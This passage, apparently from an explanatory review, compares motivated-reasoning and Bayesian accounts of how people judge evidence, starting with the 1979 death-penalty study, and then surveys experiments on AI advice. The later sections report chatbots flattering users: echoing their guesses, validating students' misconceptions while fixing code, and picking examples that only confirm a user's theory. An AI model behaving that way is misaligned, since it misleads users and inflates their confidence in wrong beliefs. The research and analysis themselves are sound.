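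| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 50.8% | 52.6% |

In every row, acceptance is slightly lower when readers have prior knowledge. The combined difference is about 3 percentage points, with a standard error of at least 2.5, so it could be zero or as large as 8.

Prior knowledge had little chance to make a difference in this experiment. The researchers had removed claims that seemed too familiar in a pilot study, and they told participants to treat every claim as new and to consider only the information on the screen. Participants also counted as having "some prior knowledge" if they had come across something similar. In only 2.5% of cases, participants said they had been confident they knew whether the claim was true. The evidence was also one click away, unlike in a typical web search. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, so people without prior knowledge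 could learn what they needed from the documents.

The percentages also combine right and wrong verdicts. Overall, people accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. If prior knowledge had raised the first figure to 83% and lowered the second to 26%, people would have been much better at judging the verdicts but would have accepted just as many in total. The average could therefore stay the same whether knowledge had no effect or helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Distinguishing these possibilities would require separate figures for right and wrong verdicts at each level of familiarity.

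## The death-penalty experiment of 1979 and two explanations of its result

In the best-known experiment on how prior attitudes affect the judgement of evidence, Lord, Ross and Lepper (*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, 1979) gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same two studies, one favouring each side. Both groups thought better of the study that agreed with them, and both said they were more convinced of their view afterwards. Many psychologists took this as a sign that people reason towards the conclusion they want. The rival explanation is that the students sensibly doubted a source that contradicted what they thought they knew.

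### Two invented studies

Lord and colleagues first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class. They invited back 24 who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, choosing students who held firm, consistent views and thought existing research supported those views.

Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The other compared rates within states before and after they adopted it. For half of the students, the comparison of neighbouring states supported deterrence and the before-and-after comparison counted against it. For the other half, the results were reversed, so a preference for one method could not explain why students favoured one conclusion.

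*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure. Students first got a card with one study's result and rated how much it had changed their views, on scales from −8 to 8. They then read how the study worked and what its critics said, rated how well done and how convincing it was, and wrote a short explanation. After that, they rated the change in their views again and repeated the steps with the other study.

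| Average rating, from −8 to 8 | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study for deterrence: how well done | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study against deterrence: how well done | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Study for deterrence: how convincing | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Study against deterrence: how convincing | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Opponents weren't much impressed by either study, but they clearly preferred the one against deterrence. Lord and colleagues called this pattern biased assimilation: accepting evidence for one's own view at face value while looking for faults in evidence against it. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) reprints some of the students' comments. When the comparison of neighbouring states favoured deterrence, one supporter praised the researchers for using "a carefully selected group of states". When the same comparison went against deterrence, another supporter complained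 of "too many flaws in the picking of the states".

### Whether their views moved apart

Attitude polarisation occurs when people on opposite sides both become more extreme after seeing the same evidence. By the end of the experiment, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. This result became famous because one would expect one study on each side to make everybody a little less sure.

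It is also the less reliable of the two results. When students had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving in its direction. Supporters went down by 0.7 points after the study against deterrence, and opponents went up by 0.4 after the study for it. Both studies seemed to push each group further towards its own side only after the details, the criticism and the written explanation.

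The students estimated all these changes themselves. Someone who has just explained why one study is sound and the other worthless may report the change in view that this judgement implies, whether or not it happened. In 2014, Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got similar ratings of the studies. Supporters and opponents also reported moving apart, by 2.58 and 3.06 points respectively. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's stated views before and after the reading has found polarisation.

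The original experiment also lacked a comparison group, because everyone read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned other participants to different mixtures, with up to two studies for deterrence or up to two against it. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how certain they were that the death penalty reduces crime:

| Change in belief per study read | Study for deterrence | Study against deterrence |
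|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| Moderates | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| Conservatives | +0.11 | −0.50 |

Every group moved in the direction of the evidence. Both liberals, who mostly opposed the death penalty, and conservatives, who mostly supported it, moved more after the unwelcome study than after the welcome one. The sizes of these shifts are rough estimates because there were only 121 conservatives, and the limits of the scale may account for part of the pattern. Still, we would expect the opposite pattern if people simply dismissed unwelcome evidence. Support for the death penalty itself changed less, perhaps because many people favour or oppose it for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

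Polarisation sometimes happens, but *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) concluded that reading mixed evidence infrequently causes a real shift from a moderate to a more extreme position. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarisation in the changes people reported in their views on capital punishment. The evidence for biased assimilation is much stronger. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) treats it as well established, and notes that people judge the experts behind the evidence in the same way as the evidence. Any explanation therefore has to account for the lopsided ratings, but may not need to account for polarisation.

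### Reasoning towards a welcome conclusion

Most psychologists explained the result as motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between reasoning with the goal of being accurate and reasoning with the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. People with the second goal tend to recall the facts and apply the standards that are most likely to lead to that conclusion. But Kunda added that people can only believe what they can justify in a way that seems reasonable to them.

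A supporter of the death penalty who reads a study finding that it doesn't deter murder might ask whether she *must* believe this unwelcome result, and look for a reason not to. She might read on the critics' card that ten different pairs of states could have given the opposite answer, find this reasonable, and rate the study lower. When the other study supports her view, she would ask only whether she *can* believe it, and stop looking as soon as the answer is yes. Her bias lies in checking one study harder than the other, even though she has told herself nothing false.

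Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, observed this uneven checking in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, raised more objections to them, and judged those arguments weaker. Experts also check unevenly. MacCoun describes a 1977 experiment in which Mahoney asked specialists in behaviour modification to review a research manuscript. Every version described the same method but gave different results, and reviewers preferred the versions that suited their own school of thought. Reviewers who got unwelcome results were also more likely to notice a typing error that Mahoney had left in the manuscript by accident.

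*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports experiments on gun control and affirmative action in which participants argued against the arguments they disagreed with, accepted the ones they liked, and looked for arguments from their own side when they could choose what to read. Their attitudes became more extreme, especially if they had started with strong views or knew a lot about politics. These results suggest that political knowledge moderates the effect of prior attitude by making it larger.

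Kunda's limit may explain this. If people need a respectable reason to reject what they don't want to believe, those who know more have more reasons available. A supporter who knows something about crime statistics can object that neighbouring states differ in poverty and policing as well as in their laws. Without that knowledge, the supporter may have to accept the study or reject it without a reason. Knowledge may also help people find material they agree with. Because participants could choose some of their reading, those with opposite views did not always see the same arguments.

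### Judging a source by what it reports

If an unfamiliar bathroom scale showed your weight as 30 kilograms, you would conclude that it was broken, even if you had no preference about what you weighed. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) examined whether people treat research in the same way. According to MacCoun, Koehler gave participants weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them studies of high or low quality. Participants rated studies that agreed with those beliefs more favourably, and more so when the beliefs were strong. Because the issues were fictitious, participants could have had little stake in the answer. This suggests that a prior belief can produce biased assimilation more or less by itself.

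Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, applied similar reasoning to newspapers. A reader who can't check a story directly tends to think a newspaper is better if its reports fit what the reader already believes.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how large such effects could be. Let p be the probability that a reader gives to a claim, and r the probability that the reader gives to the source's being reliable. A reliable source reports the truth. An unreliable one reports "true" or "false" at random, as if by tossing a coin. The chance of the report "false" then depends on whether the claim is true:

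chance of "false" if the claim is true = (1 − r) / 2

chance of "false" if the claim is false = r + (1 − r) / 2 = (1 + r) / 2

If the claim is true, only an unreliable source can call it false, and it does so half the time. If the claim is false, a reliable source always says so and an unreliable one does so half the time. By Bayes' rule, a reader who hears "false" ends up with:

new belief = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 + r)]

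new trust = 2r(1 − p) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 + r)]

Imagine a reader who is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder and gives a research team an 80% chance of being reliable. In 100 such cases, deterrence would be real in 90, and the team would wrongly deny it in 9 of those. Deterrence would not be real in the other 10, and the team would correctly deny it in 9 of those (8 because it is reliable and 1 by luck). The team would therefore deny deterrence in 18 cases. Deterrence is real in 9 of the 18, so after a denial the reader's belief falls from 90% to 50%. The team is reliable in 8 of the 18, so trust falls from 80% to 44%.

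Another reader starts out 50% sure that deterrence is real. Out of 100 cases, deterrence is real in 50, and the team denies it in 5 of those. The team also denies it in 45 of the other 50, in 40 of them because the team is reliable. That makes 50 denials in total. Deterrence is real in 5 of these cases and the team is reliable in 40, so the reader's belief in deterrence falls to 10% and trust in the team stays at 80%.

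| Starting belief | Report | New belief | New trust (80% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | False | 50% | 44% |
| 50% | False | 10% | 80% |
| 90% | True | 99% | 88% |
| 99% | False | 92% | 7% |

The readers who started at 90% and 50% both moved 40 points after hearing "false", but only the one who started at 90% lost trust in the source. So in this model, a drop in trust doesn't mean that someone ignored the evidence. The undecided reader's trust didn't change because they thought a reliable team and an unreliable one were equally likely to report "false". The reader at 90% expected a reliable team to report "true", so hearing "false" lowered their trust in the team as well as their belief in the claim.

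A reader who has lost trust in the team also responds less to its later reports. Suppose the team reports that an unrelated claim is false, and both readers had thought the claim 50% likely to be true. The reader who still trusts the team lowers that estimate to 10%, while the reader who lost trust lowers it only to 28%.

A reader who follows this rule can still be wrong. Someone who is 90% sure of a falsehood will trust an honest source less for contradicting it, and will end up trusting sources that repeat it. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang model people who learn how accurate their sources are by comparing the reports with their own reasoning. In their model, small biases in that reasoning can lead to large ideological differences in whom people trust, even when they see a wide range of sources.

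### The 1979 studies in the same model

The students read two studies that disagreed. Suppose a supporter is 90% sure that the death penalty deters crime and gives each research team an 80% chance of being reliable. After reading both reports, the supporter is still 90% sure, because equally trusted reports in opposite directions cancel out. But the teams can't both be reliable, and the supporter thinks the one that found deterrence is much more likely to be. Trust in that team stays at 80%, while trust in the other falls to 9%. For an opponent who gives deterrence a 10% chance, the trust figures are reversed.

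The simplest version of the model thus produces biased assimilation without polarisation, which is roughly what researchers find when they compare views before and after the reading. In a passage that MacCoun quotes, Lord and colleagues mainly fault how the students used the evidence, rather than their lopsided judgements of the studies. The students judged the evidence in the light of their belief and then used it as further support for that belief, which counts the belief twice. A supporter who follows Bayes' rule counts it once and stays at 90%.

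The students, however, had read how each study worked, so they could judge its method as well as its conclusion. A surprising result is a good reason to suspect a hidden flaw, but it isn't a reason to call a choice of states careless if the same choice seemed careful when the result was different. People's ratings of a method they can see should depend less on the conclusion than their ratings of an unknown team's honesty, so the students' comments on the choice of states fit motivated reasoning somewhat better.

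If some polarisation is real, Bayes' rule can explain that too, but only with further assumptions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, prove that evidence can never move two people's beliefs in opposite directions if they agree on how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. It can if they disagree about something else that affects the evidence. In one example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so the same board makes the first surer that Smith is the stronger player and the second surer that Jones is.

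For the death-penalty experiment, Jern and colleagues suggest that the other factor could be expert opinion. If the experts are right, a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth. If they are wrong, their bias interferes and a study is equally likely to come out either way. One study for deterrence and one against it is then almost three times as likely when the experts are wrong (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) as when they are right (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). A supporter who thinks that most experts deny deterrence will therefore take the conflict as evidence that the experts are wrong. With the probabilities in the example, such a supporter's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%, and that of an opponent with mirror-image beliefs falls from 20% to 12%.

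However, Lord and colleagues chose students who thought that the research supported their own view. If the supporter in the example thinks it 80% likely that the experts agree about deterrence, the same calculation lowers belief from 80% to 69%. Expert opinion and existing research aren't quite the same, but a student who thought the research supported deterrence would probably have expected the experts to believe in it too.

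Jern and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need this assumption, in which one study points to a very strong deterrent effect and the other to a very weak one. A supporter who already thought a very strong effect was most likely goes from 80% to 85%. Jern and colleagues claim only that the published results can't rule out such explanations, not that either version describes what the students were thinking. Benoît and Dubra (2016) likewise argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that polarisation is consistent with unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

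In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst objects that explanations of this kind cannot justify polarisation that people could have predicted. On standard Bayesian assumptions, your opinion today should equal your best estimate of your rational opinion tomorrow. A student who could foresee that a mixed pair of studies would make her more confident should therefore have been more confident already. The objection is weaker if the student did not know what the studies would find.

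### Why both explanations fit the same data

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that two common designs for detecting motivated reasoning share a weakness, because both change something besides the reader's motivation. In one, researchers describe the same method but vary whether its conclusion suits the reader, much as Lord and colleagues did. In the other, they attribute the same information to a party the reader likes or dislikes. A supporter of the death penalty usually wants it to deter murder and also believes it does, so a study against deterrence is both unwelcome and surprising. An endorsement from a reader's own party is pleasing, but it is also informative if the reader thinks the party has good judgement.

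The finding about political knowledge is ambiguous in the same way. If people who know more are also more certain of their views, the source model predicts that they will resist more. In the table above, the reader who starts at 99% drops only 7 points and loses almost all trust in the source, while the reader who starts at 90% drops 40 points. That difference can arise without the more certain reader being any better at explaining away evidence. *The Intersection of Moral Psychology & Belief Formation*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, concludes that the evidence can't settle whether cognitive sophistication makes people more biased.

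Researchers also did not assign political knowledge at random. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments that varied something close to it, the information people had about a policy. Giving people this information made them rely less on their party's position, while getting them to think harder did not. The information was brief, but the result counts against the idea that knowing more usually makes partisans more partisan.

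Both explanations can also be true of the same person. Someone may become 90% confident in a belief through years of wishful thinking and then apply Bayes' rule correctly to the next study. An experiment that examines only how they respond to that study would not detect the earlier wishful thinking.

### Designs that could separate them

To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary how welcome news is without varying how surprising it is. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, review several attempts. Some researchers tell participants the exact probability that a message is true, so they can compare participants' answers with the one correct answer given by Bayes' rule. In these experiments, people generally revise their beliefs in the right direction, but not by the right amount.

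Thaler (2024) found a neater solution. Participants first estimated a quantity by naming a value that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then got a message, from a source that might be wrong, saying that the truth was above or below that value. Every participant was therefore like the undecided reader in the table, whose trust should be the same whichever message they get. But participants tended to trust messages more when they supported what the participants wanted to believe. A difference in prior belief can't explain this, so it is good evidence that wishes affect trust. However, messages of this kind are rare outside a laboratory.

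Little and Nunnari wanted a test that works with ordinary political information, so they tested whether the order in which people receive it matters. Under Bayes' rule, the same facts should lead to the same belief in any order. But if learning that your party backs a proposal makes you want to like it, learning this first should change how you read the arguments. They used real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They randomly varied which party's endorsements people saw, and whether people saw them before or after reasons for or against the proposition.

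An endorsement from people's own party changed their voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. People also found arguments more persuasive when they matched their earlier opinion. Researchers have often cited both patterns as evidence of motivated reasoning. Yet the endorsement had no more influence when it came first, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of order. People seem to have used the endorsement as information. However, this test can only detect a motive that the endorsement triggers. Someone who has cared about the death penalty for years has the motive from the start, so changing the order won't reveal it.

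In another experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading about the proposition, having to argue in favour instead of against made an intention to vote for it about 7% more likely. Among people who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side in advance apparently changed how people took in the information. In a planned test of memory, people remembered the facts on their own side slightly better, as expected, but the difference could be due to chance.

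This may explain the 1979 result. Lord and colleagues' students had to explain their judgements in writing just before they reported moving apart, and explaining a judgement in writing is close to arguing for it. But the written explanation came together with the details and the criticism, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The 2014 participants also reported hardly any movement against their own side even after seeing only a study's result, before they had written anything about it.

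## AI advice that confirms or contradicts a first guess

The students in the 1979 experiment held firm views on the death penalty, but someone who asks an AI system about a rash or a headache may have only a guess made a few seconds earlier. People give up such guesses easily, but they still react differently to advice that confirms a guess than to advice that contradicts it. A chatbot can also detect the guess in the question and repeat it.

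### A spoken second opinion on a diagnosis

In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people each diagnosed eight invented patients. For each patient, they read a description of the symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice assistant then recommended a diagnosis and gave reasons for it, and participants chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again. The researchers had scripted every recommendation, and the assistant confirmed each participant's first choice for four patients and contradicted it for the other four.

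| | Assistant confirmed | Assistant contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Confidence before | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Confidence after | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time to choose again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the results cannot show whether people were wise to change their minds.

For half of the patients, the assistant spoke in a human-like voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and for the other half in a flat, machine-like one. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, though no more competent. Again, this greater trust didn't lead them to follow the assistant's advice more closely. The estimates rule out a large effect of voice on confidence or decision time, but are too imprecise to rule out a large effect on changes of diagnosis. Participants thought both voices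 sounded fairly artificial, so a real human voice might have made a difference.

About 85% of the participants were under 35, and most came from the researchers' extended networks. People judging their own symptoms might be more reluctant to give up a diagnosis they hope for, or might trust their own sense of their body over a machine.

### Is the uneven change in confidence a bias?

Confidence rose by almost a point when the AI's advice confirmed a first guess and hardly fell when the advice contradicted it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence from contradiction as they would gain from confirmation.

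When people can switch answers, confirmation can raise their confidence more than contradiction lowers it, even if they are unbiased. Suppose someone is 60% sure of one diagnosis and gives two others 20% each. They think the assistant is right 70% of the time and names each wrong diagnosis 15% of the time. By Bayes' rule, confirmation raises their confidence in their first choice to about 88%. If the assistant names another diagnosis instead, their confidence in that one rises to 54% and their confidence in their first choice falls to 35%, so they should switch. Their confidence in whichever diagnosis they currently favor therefore rises by 28 points after confirmation and falls by 6 after contradiction.

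Participants' confidence ratings partly fit this. Those who switched diagnoses were slightly more confident in the new one than they had been in the old one (+0.24), while those who kept their diagnosis despite the contradiction lost some confidence (−0.36).

The researchers repeated the comparison using only the trials in which people kept their first diagnosis, and the gap between confirmation and contradiction was just as large. This is better evidence of bias, but it compares different sets of trials. People who keep their diagnosis after a contradiction are mostly those who were surer of it or who trust the assistant less, and people who trust it less should also gain less confidence when it agrees with them. If confirmation would have raised confidence by 0.5 points in these trials and by 1.5 in the others, the average gain would still be 0.96, but the loss of 0.36 after a contradiction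 would not be much smaller than the 0.5 gain in the same trials. The longer decision times are also ambiguous, because anyone who takes a contradiction seriously needs time to reconsider.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own diagnosis.

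### Switching sides and shifting in strength

Someone who keeps the same opinion may still hold it more or less strongly than before. To capture both kinds of change, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, used two measures. Their 304 participants rated claims from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), read an AI's message and rated the claims again. The slider could not stop at 50, so everyone had to take a side. A belief switch means crossing the midpoint. A belief shift is the distance moved towards the AI's position:

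belief shift = a × (final rating − first rating)

Here a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. If the AI says a claim is false, a reader who goes from 90 to 60 has shifted by 30 points without switching, while one who goes from 55 to 45 has switched but shifted by only 10.

Each participant judged 12 factual claims, on which the AI was always right, and 12 opinions, on which it agreed with them half the time. The results fell into five categories:

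| Change after reading the AI's message | Share of all trials |
|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Already agreed with the AI and became surer | 28.7% |
| Disagreed with the AI and became less sure, without switching | 9.0% |
| No change | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

The AI disagreed with people's first answer in about 43% of trials, and people switched to its answer in nearly half of those, much as in the diagnosis experiment. The most common change, though, was that people became more confident in the answer they already had, which would not have shown up in a count of switches alone.

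Many of the shifts away from the AI's position were misunderstandings. Participants misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of trials, and they moved away from its actual position in 75% of those trials, compared with 13% of the other trials.

The researchers also varied how the messages were written. Messages with more facts, figures and sources produced more switches and larger shifts. Hedged messages shifted beliefs by 10.6 points on average, neutral ones by 15.6 and very confident ones by 13.2. Neutral messages also produced significantly more switches than hedged ones. Very confident messages did not, but that doesn't show they were less effective than neutral ones.

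People with stronger initial beliefs switched sides less often and moved less along the scale. This is partly due to the scale itself, because someone who starts at 55 has to move only 6 points to cross the midpoint, while someone who starts at 95 has to move 46.

Perceived agreement had a much larger effect, with shifts about 25 points smaller when people thought the AI agreed with them. Again, the scale explains much of this, because people have less room to move towards an AI that already agrees with them, so the result doesn't show that disagreement is more persuasive. But these participants didn't simply dismiss unwelcome answers. Even on matters of opinion, the share of answers on the AI's side rose from 50% to 65%.

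### How a chatbot produces the agreement

In these experiments, the researchers decided when the AI would agree. An ordinary chatbot can agree with a user through sycophancy. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he thinks his rash is ringworm and asks for its opinion. The chatbot calls this a reasonable guess and lists the signs of ringworm. He now believes that he and the chatbot reached the same conclusion independently, but the chatbot's answer started from his guess.

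Users can reveal their guess without stating it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, mention research showing that people often search online with phrases such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". A chatbot can also endorse a user's bad plan without saying so, by helping to carry it out and not mentioning a better one.

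Training is one reason chatbots agree with users' first guesses. Developers adjust chatbots partly based on how people rate their answers, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a more accurate one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

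Sycophancy is common even when nobody asks for it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions with two possible answers. With no special instructions, the model agreed with the user's opinion 72–80% of the time, while a model that ignored that opinion would agree about half the time. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

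### What an echo is worth as evidence

Agreement is evidence only if it is more likely when the user is right than when the user is wrong. Let p be the user's confidence in one of two possible answers, A the chance that the advisor agrees if that answer is right, and B the chance that it agrees if the answer is wrong. After the advisor agrees, Bayes' rule gives:

new confidence = pA / [pA + (1 − p)B]

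An independent advisor who is right 80% of the time has A = 0.8 and B = 0.2. Its agreement should raise a user's confidence from 60% to 86%. A chatbot that always agrees with the user has A = B = 1. The formula then reduces to p, so the user should be as confident as before, because the chatbot would have agreed whether the user was right or wrong.

Real chatbots are somewhere in between. Suppose a chatbot echoes the user in a share s of its answers and otherwise gives its own judgement, which is right 80% of the time. Then A = s + 0.8(1 − s) and B = s + 0.2(1 − s). For a user who starts at 60%:

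| Share of answers that are echoes | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 27% |
| 90% | 62% | 27% |
| 100% | 60% | (never happens) |

The right-hand column doesn't change, because a sycophantic chatbot disagrees only when it is giving its own judgement. A user who knows that a chatbot flatters people should therefore give less weight to its agreement and take its disagreement as seriously as any other source's.

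People seem to find this difficult. In the diagnosis experiment, the assistant confirmed participants' choices at random, so its agreement was not evidence about the patient, yet confidence rose by almost a point. Participants had no way of knowing that the agreement was random, but Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people became more confident when several opinions agreed, even though the opinions were redundant. A source that only repeats a reader's belief can also gain undeserved trust, since in the source-reliability model described earlier, a source looks more reliable when it reports what the reader already believes.

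### Examples that fit only the user's theory

A chatbot can mislead without flattering anyone or saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths consider a user who tells a chatbot a theory and gets back examples chosen to fit it. The user treats the examples as a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule. For example, 100 people might each start out thinking that two theories are equally likely. Half ask about the first theory and half about the second, and each sees an example that is twice as likely under the theory they asked about. Everyone is now 67% sure of the theory they asked about, but the group's average belief in each theory is still 50%, so the group as a whole has learned nothing.

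*The echo chamber in your pocket*, an article from the United Nations University, describes related modelling in which each time the AI validates a user's idea, the user moves to a bolder version of it. Even a perfectly rational user could become delusional this way.

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with 557 people and a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guessed the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. An AI then gave participants a new sequence in each of two further rounds.

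| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

When GPT-5.1 had no instructions on how to choose sequences, the results were much like those from the version designed to confirm people's guesses. Confidence rose only slightly with either version. The main harm was that people stayed confident in wrong guesses that random examples would have disproved. The puzzle doesn't involve prior attitudes, and unlike in the original task, participants couldn't propose their own sequences to test. In an ordinary conversation, a user can ask for counterexamples.

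### Novices whose chatbot confirms their mistakes

People who know little about a subject have more mistaken beliefs that an AI can confirm. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic training in machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions, but the researchers instructed one to validate the student's ideas.

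With the less sycophantic chatbot, students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a repaired one. With the sycophantic one they closed 5%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. A similar share of their questions to each chatbot were mistaken, and they relied on both to a similar extent, but they relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

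Before and after each task, students rated how sure they were that statements about the program were true. The less sycophantic chatbot made them surer of correct answers and corrected some of their wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one had no clear effect on either. The number of correct answers did not clearly differ between the two chatbots, so they differed mainly in their effect on confidence. Sycophancy also seemed to do less harm to students who used chatbots often.

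Despite the difference in results, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. Seventeen of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable, and some blamed their poor results on how they had phrased their questions. One student rejected a correct diagnosis from the less sycophantic chatbot and rated that chatbot less reliable because of it. With only 24 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in average trust. It also overstates the benefit of switching to an ordinary chatbot, because a separate model with access to the solutions identified the students' misconceptions for both chatbots.

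### Extremity, certainty and perceived bias

On political questions, a sycophantic chatbot agrees with an attitude the user may have held for years. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 3,285 participants. Some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views and others to one that challenged them. In the first experiment, a control group talked about owning cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

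The effects on attitudes were small. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o with no special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Chatbots affected how extreme people's views were mainly by presenting facts for one side, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. A chatbot with a neutral tone could therefore still push people towards extremes by presenting facts for only one side.

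Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. They also preferred the validating one, which matters more when people can choose a like-minded chatbot. But comparing a validating chatbot with a challenging one can't show whether agreement raises trust or disagreement lowers it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) makes a similar point about measuring the effects of affirmation, and compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one.

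Naveed and Fain's results suggest that people trust an AI less when it disagrees with them. Their 200 participants discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. Participants trusted the default version more (4.26 out of 5) than a version that put accuracy above agreement (3.73). Two versions instructed to be more sycophantic were not trusted significantly more than the default, perhaps because the default was already so agreeable. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, since participants rated it as less respectful.

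People trusted the accuracy-first version less, but they changed their opinions about as often with it as with the others. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% for the default. But confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the most sycophantic version, so disagreement may not fully explain the drops.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that sycophancy need not make people more extreme. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or no chatbot.

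The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to move people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

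Conlon and Schwardmann explain this by saying that the ordinary chatbot still told people things they hadn't considered. More than a third of the points it raised went against the user's leaning, and it made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. It is easier to tell people something new about a decision they have only just read about than about gun control, where they have probably already heard the other side's arguments.

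## Warnings that the chatbot is biased, and attitudes towards AI itself

Before people ask a chatbot anything, they may have heard that it favors the other side in politics. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have said that it reproduces human prejudices. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much such claims weaken a chatbot's influence. They warned some people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, then had it argue with them about economics.

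### A warning aimed at the reader's party

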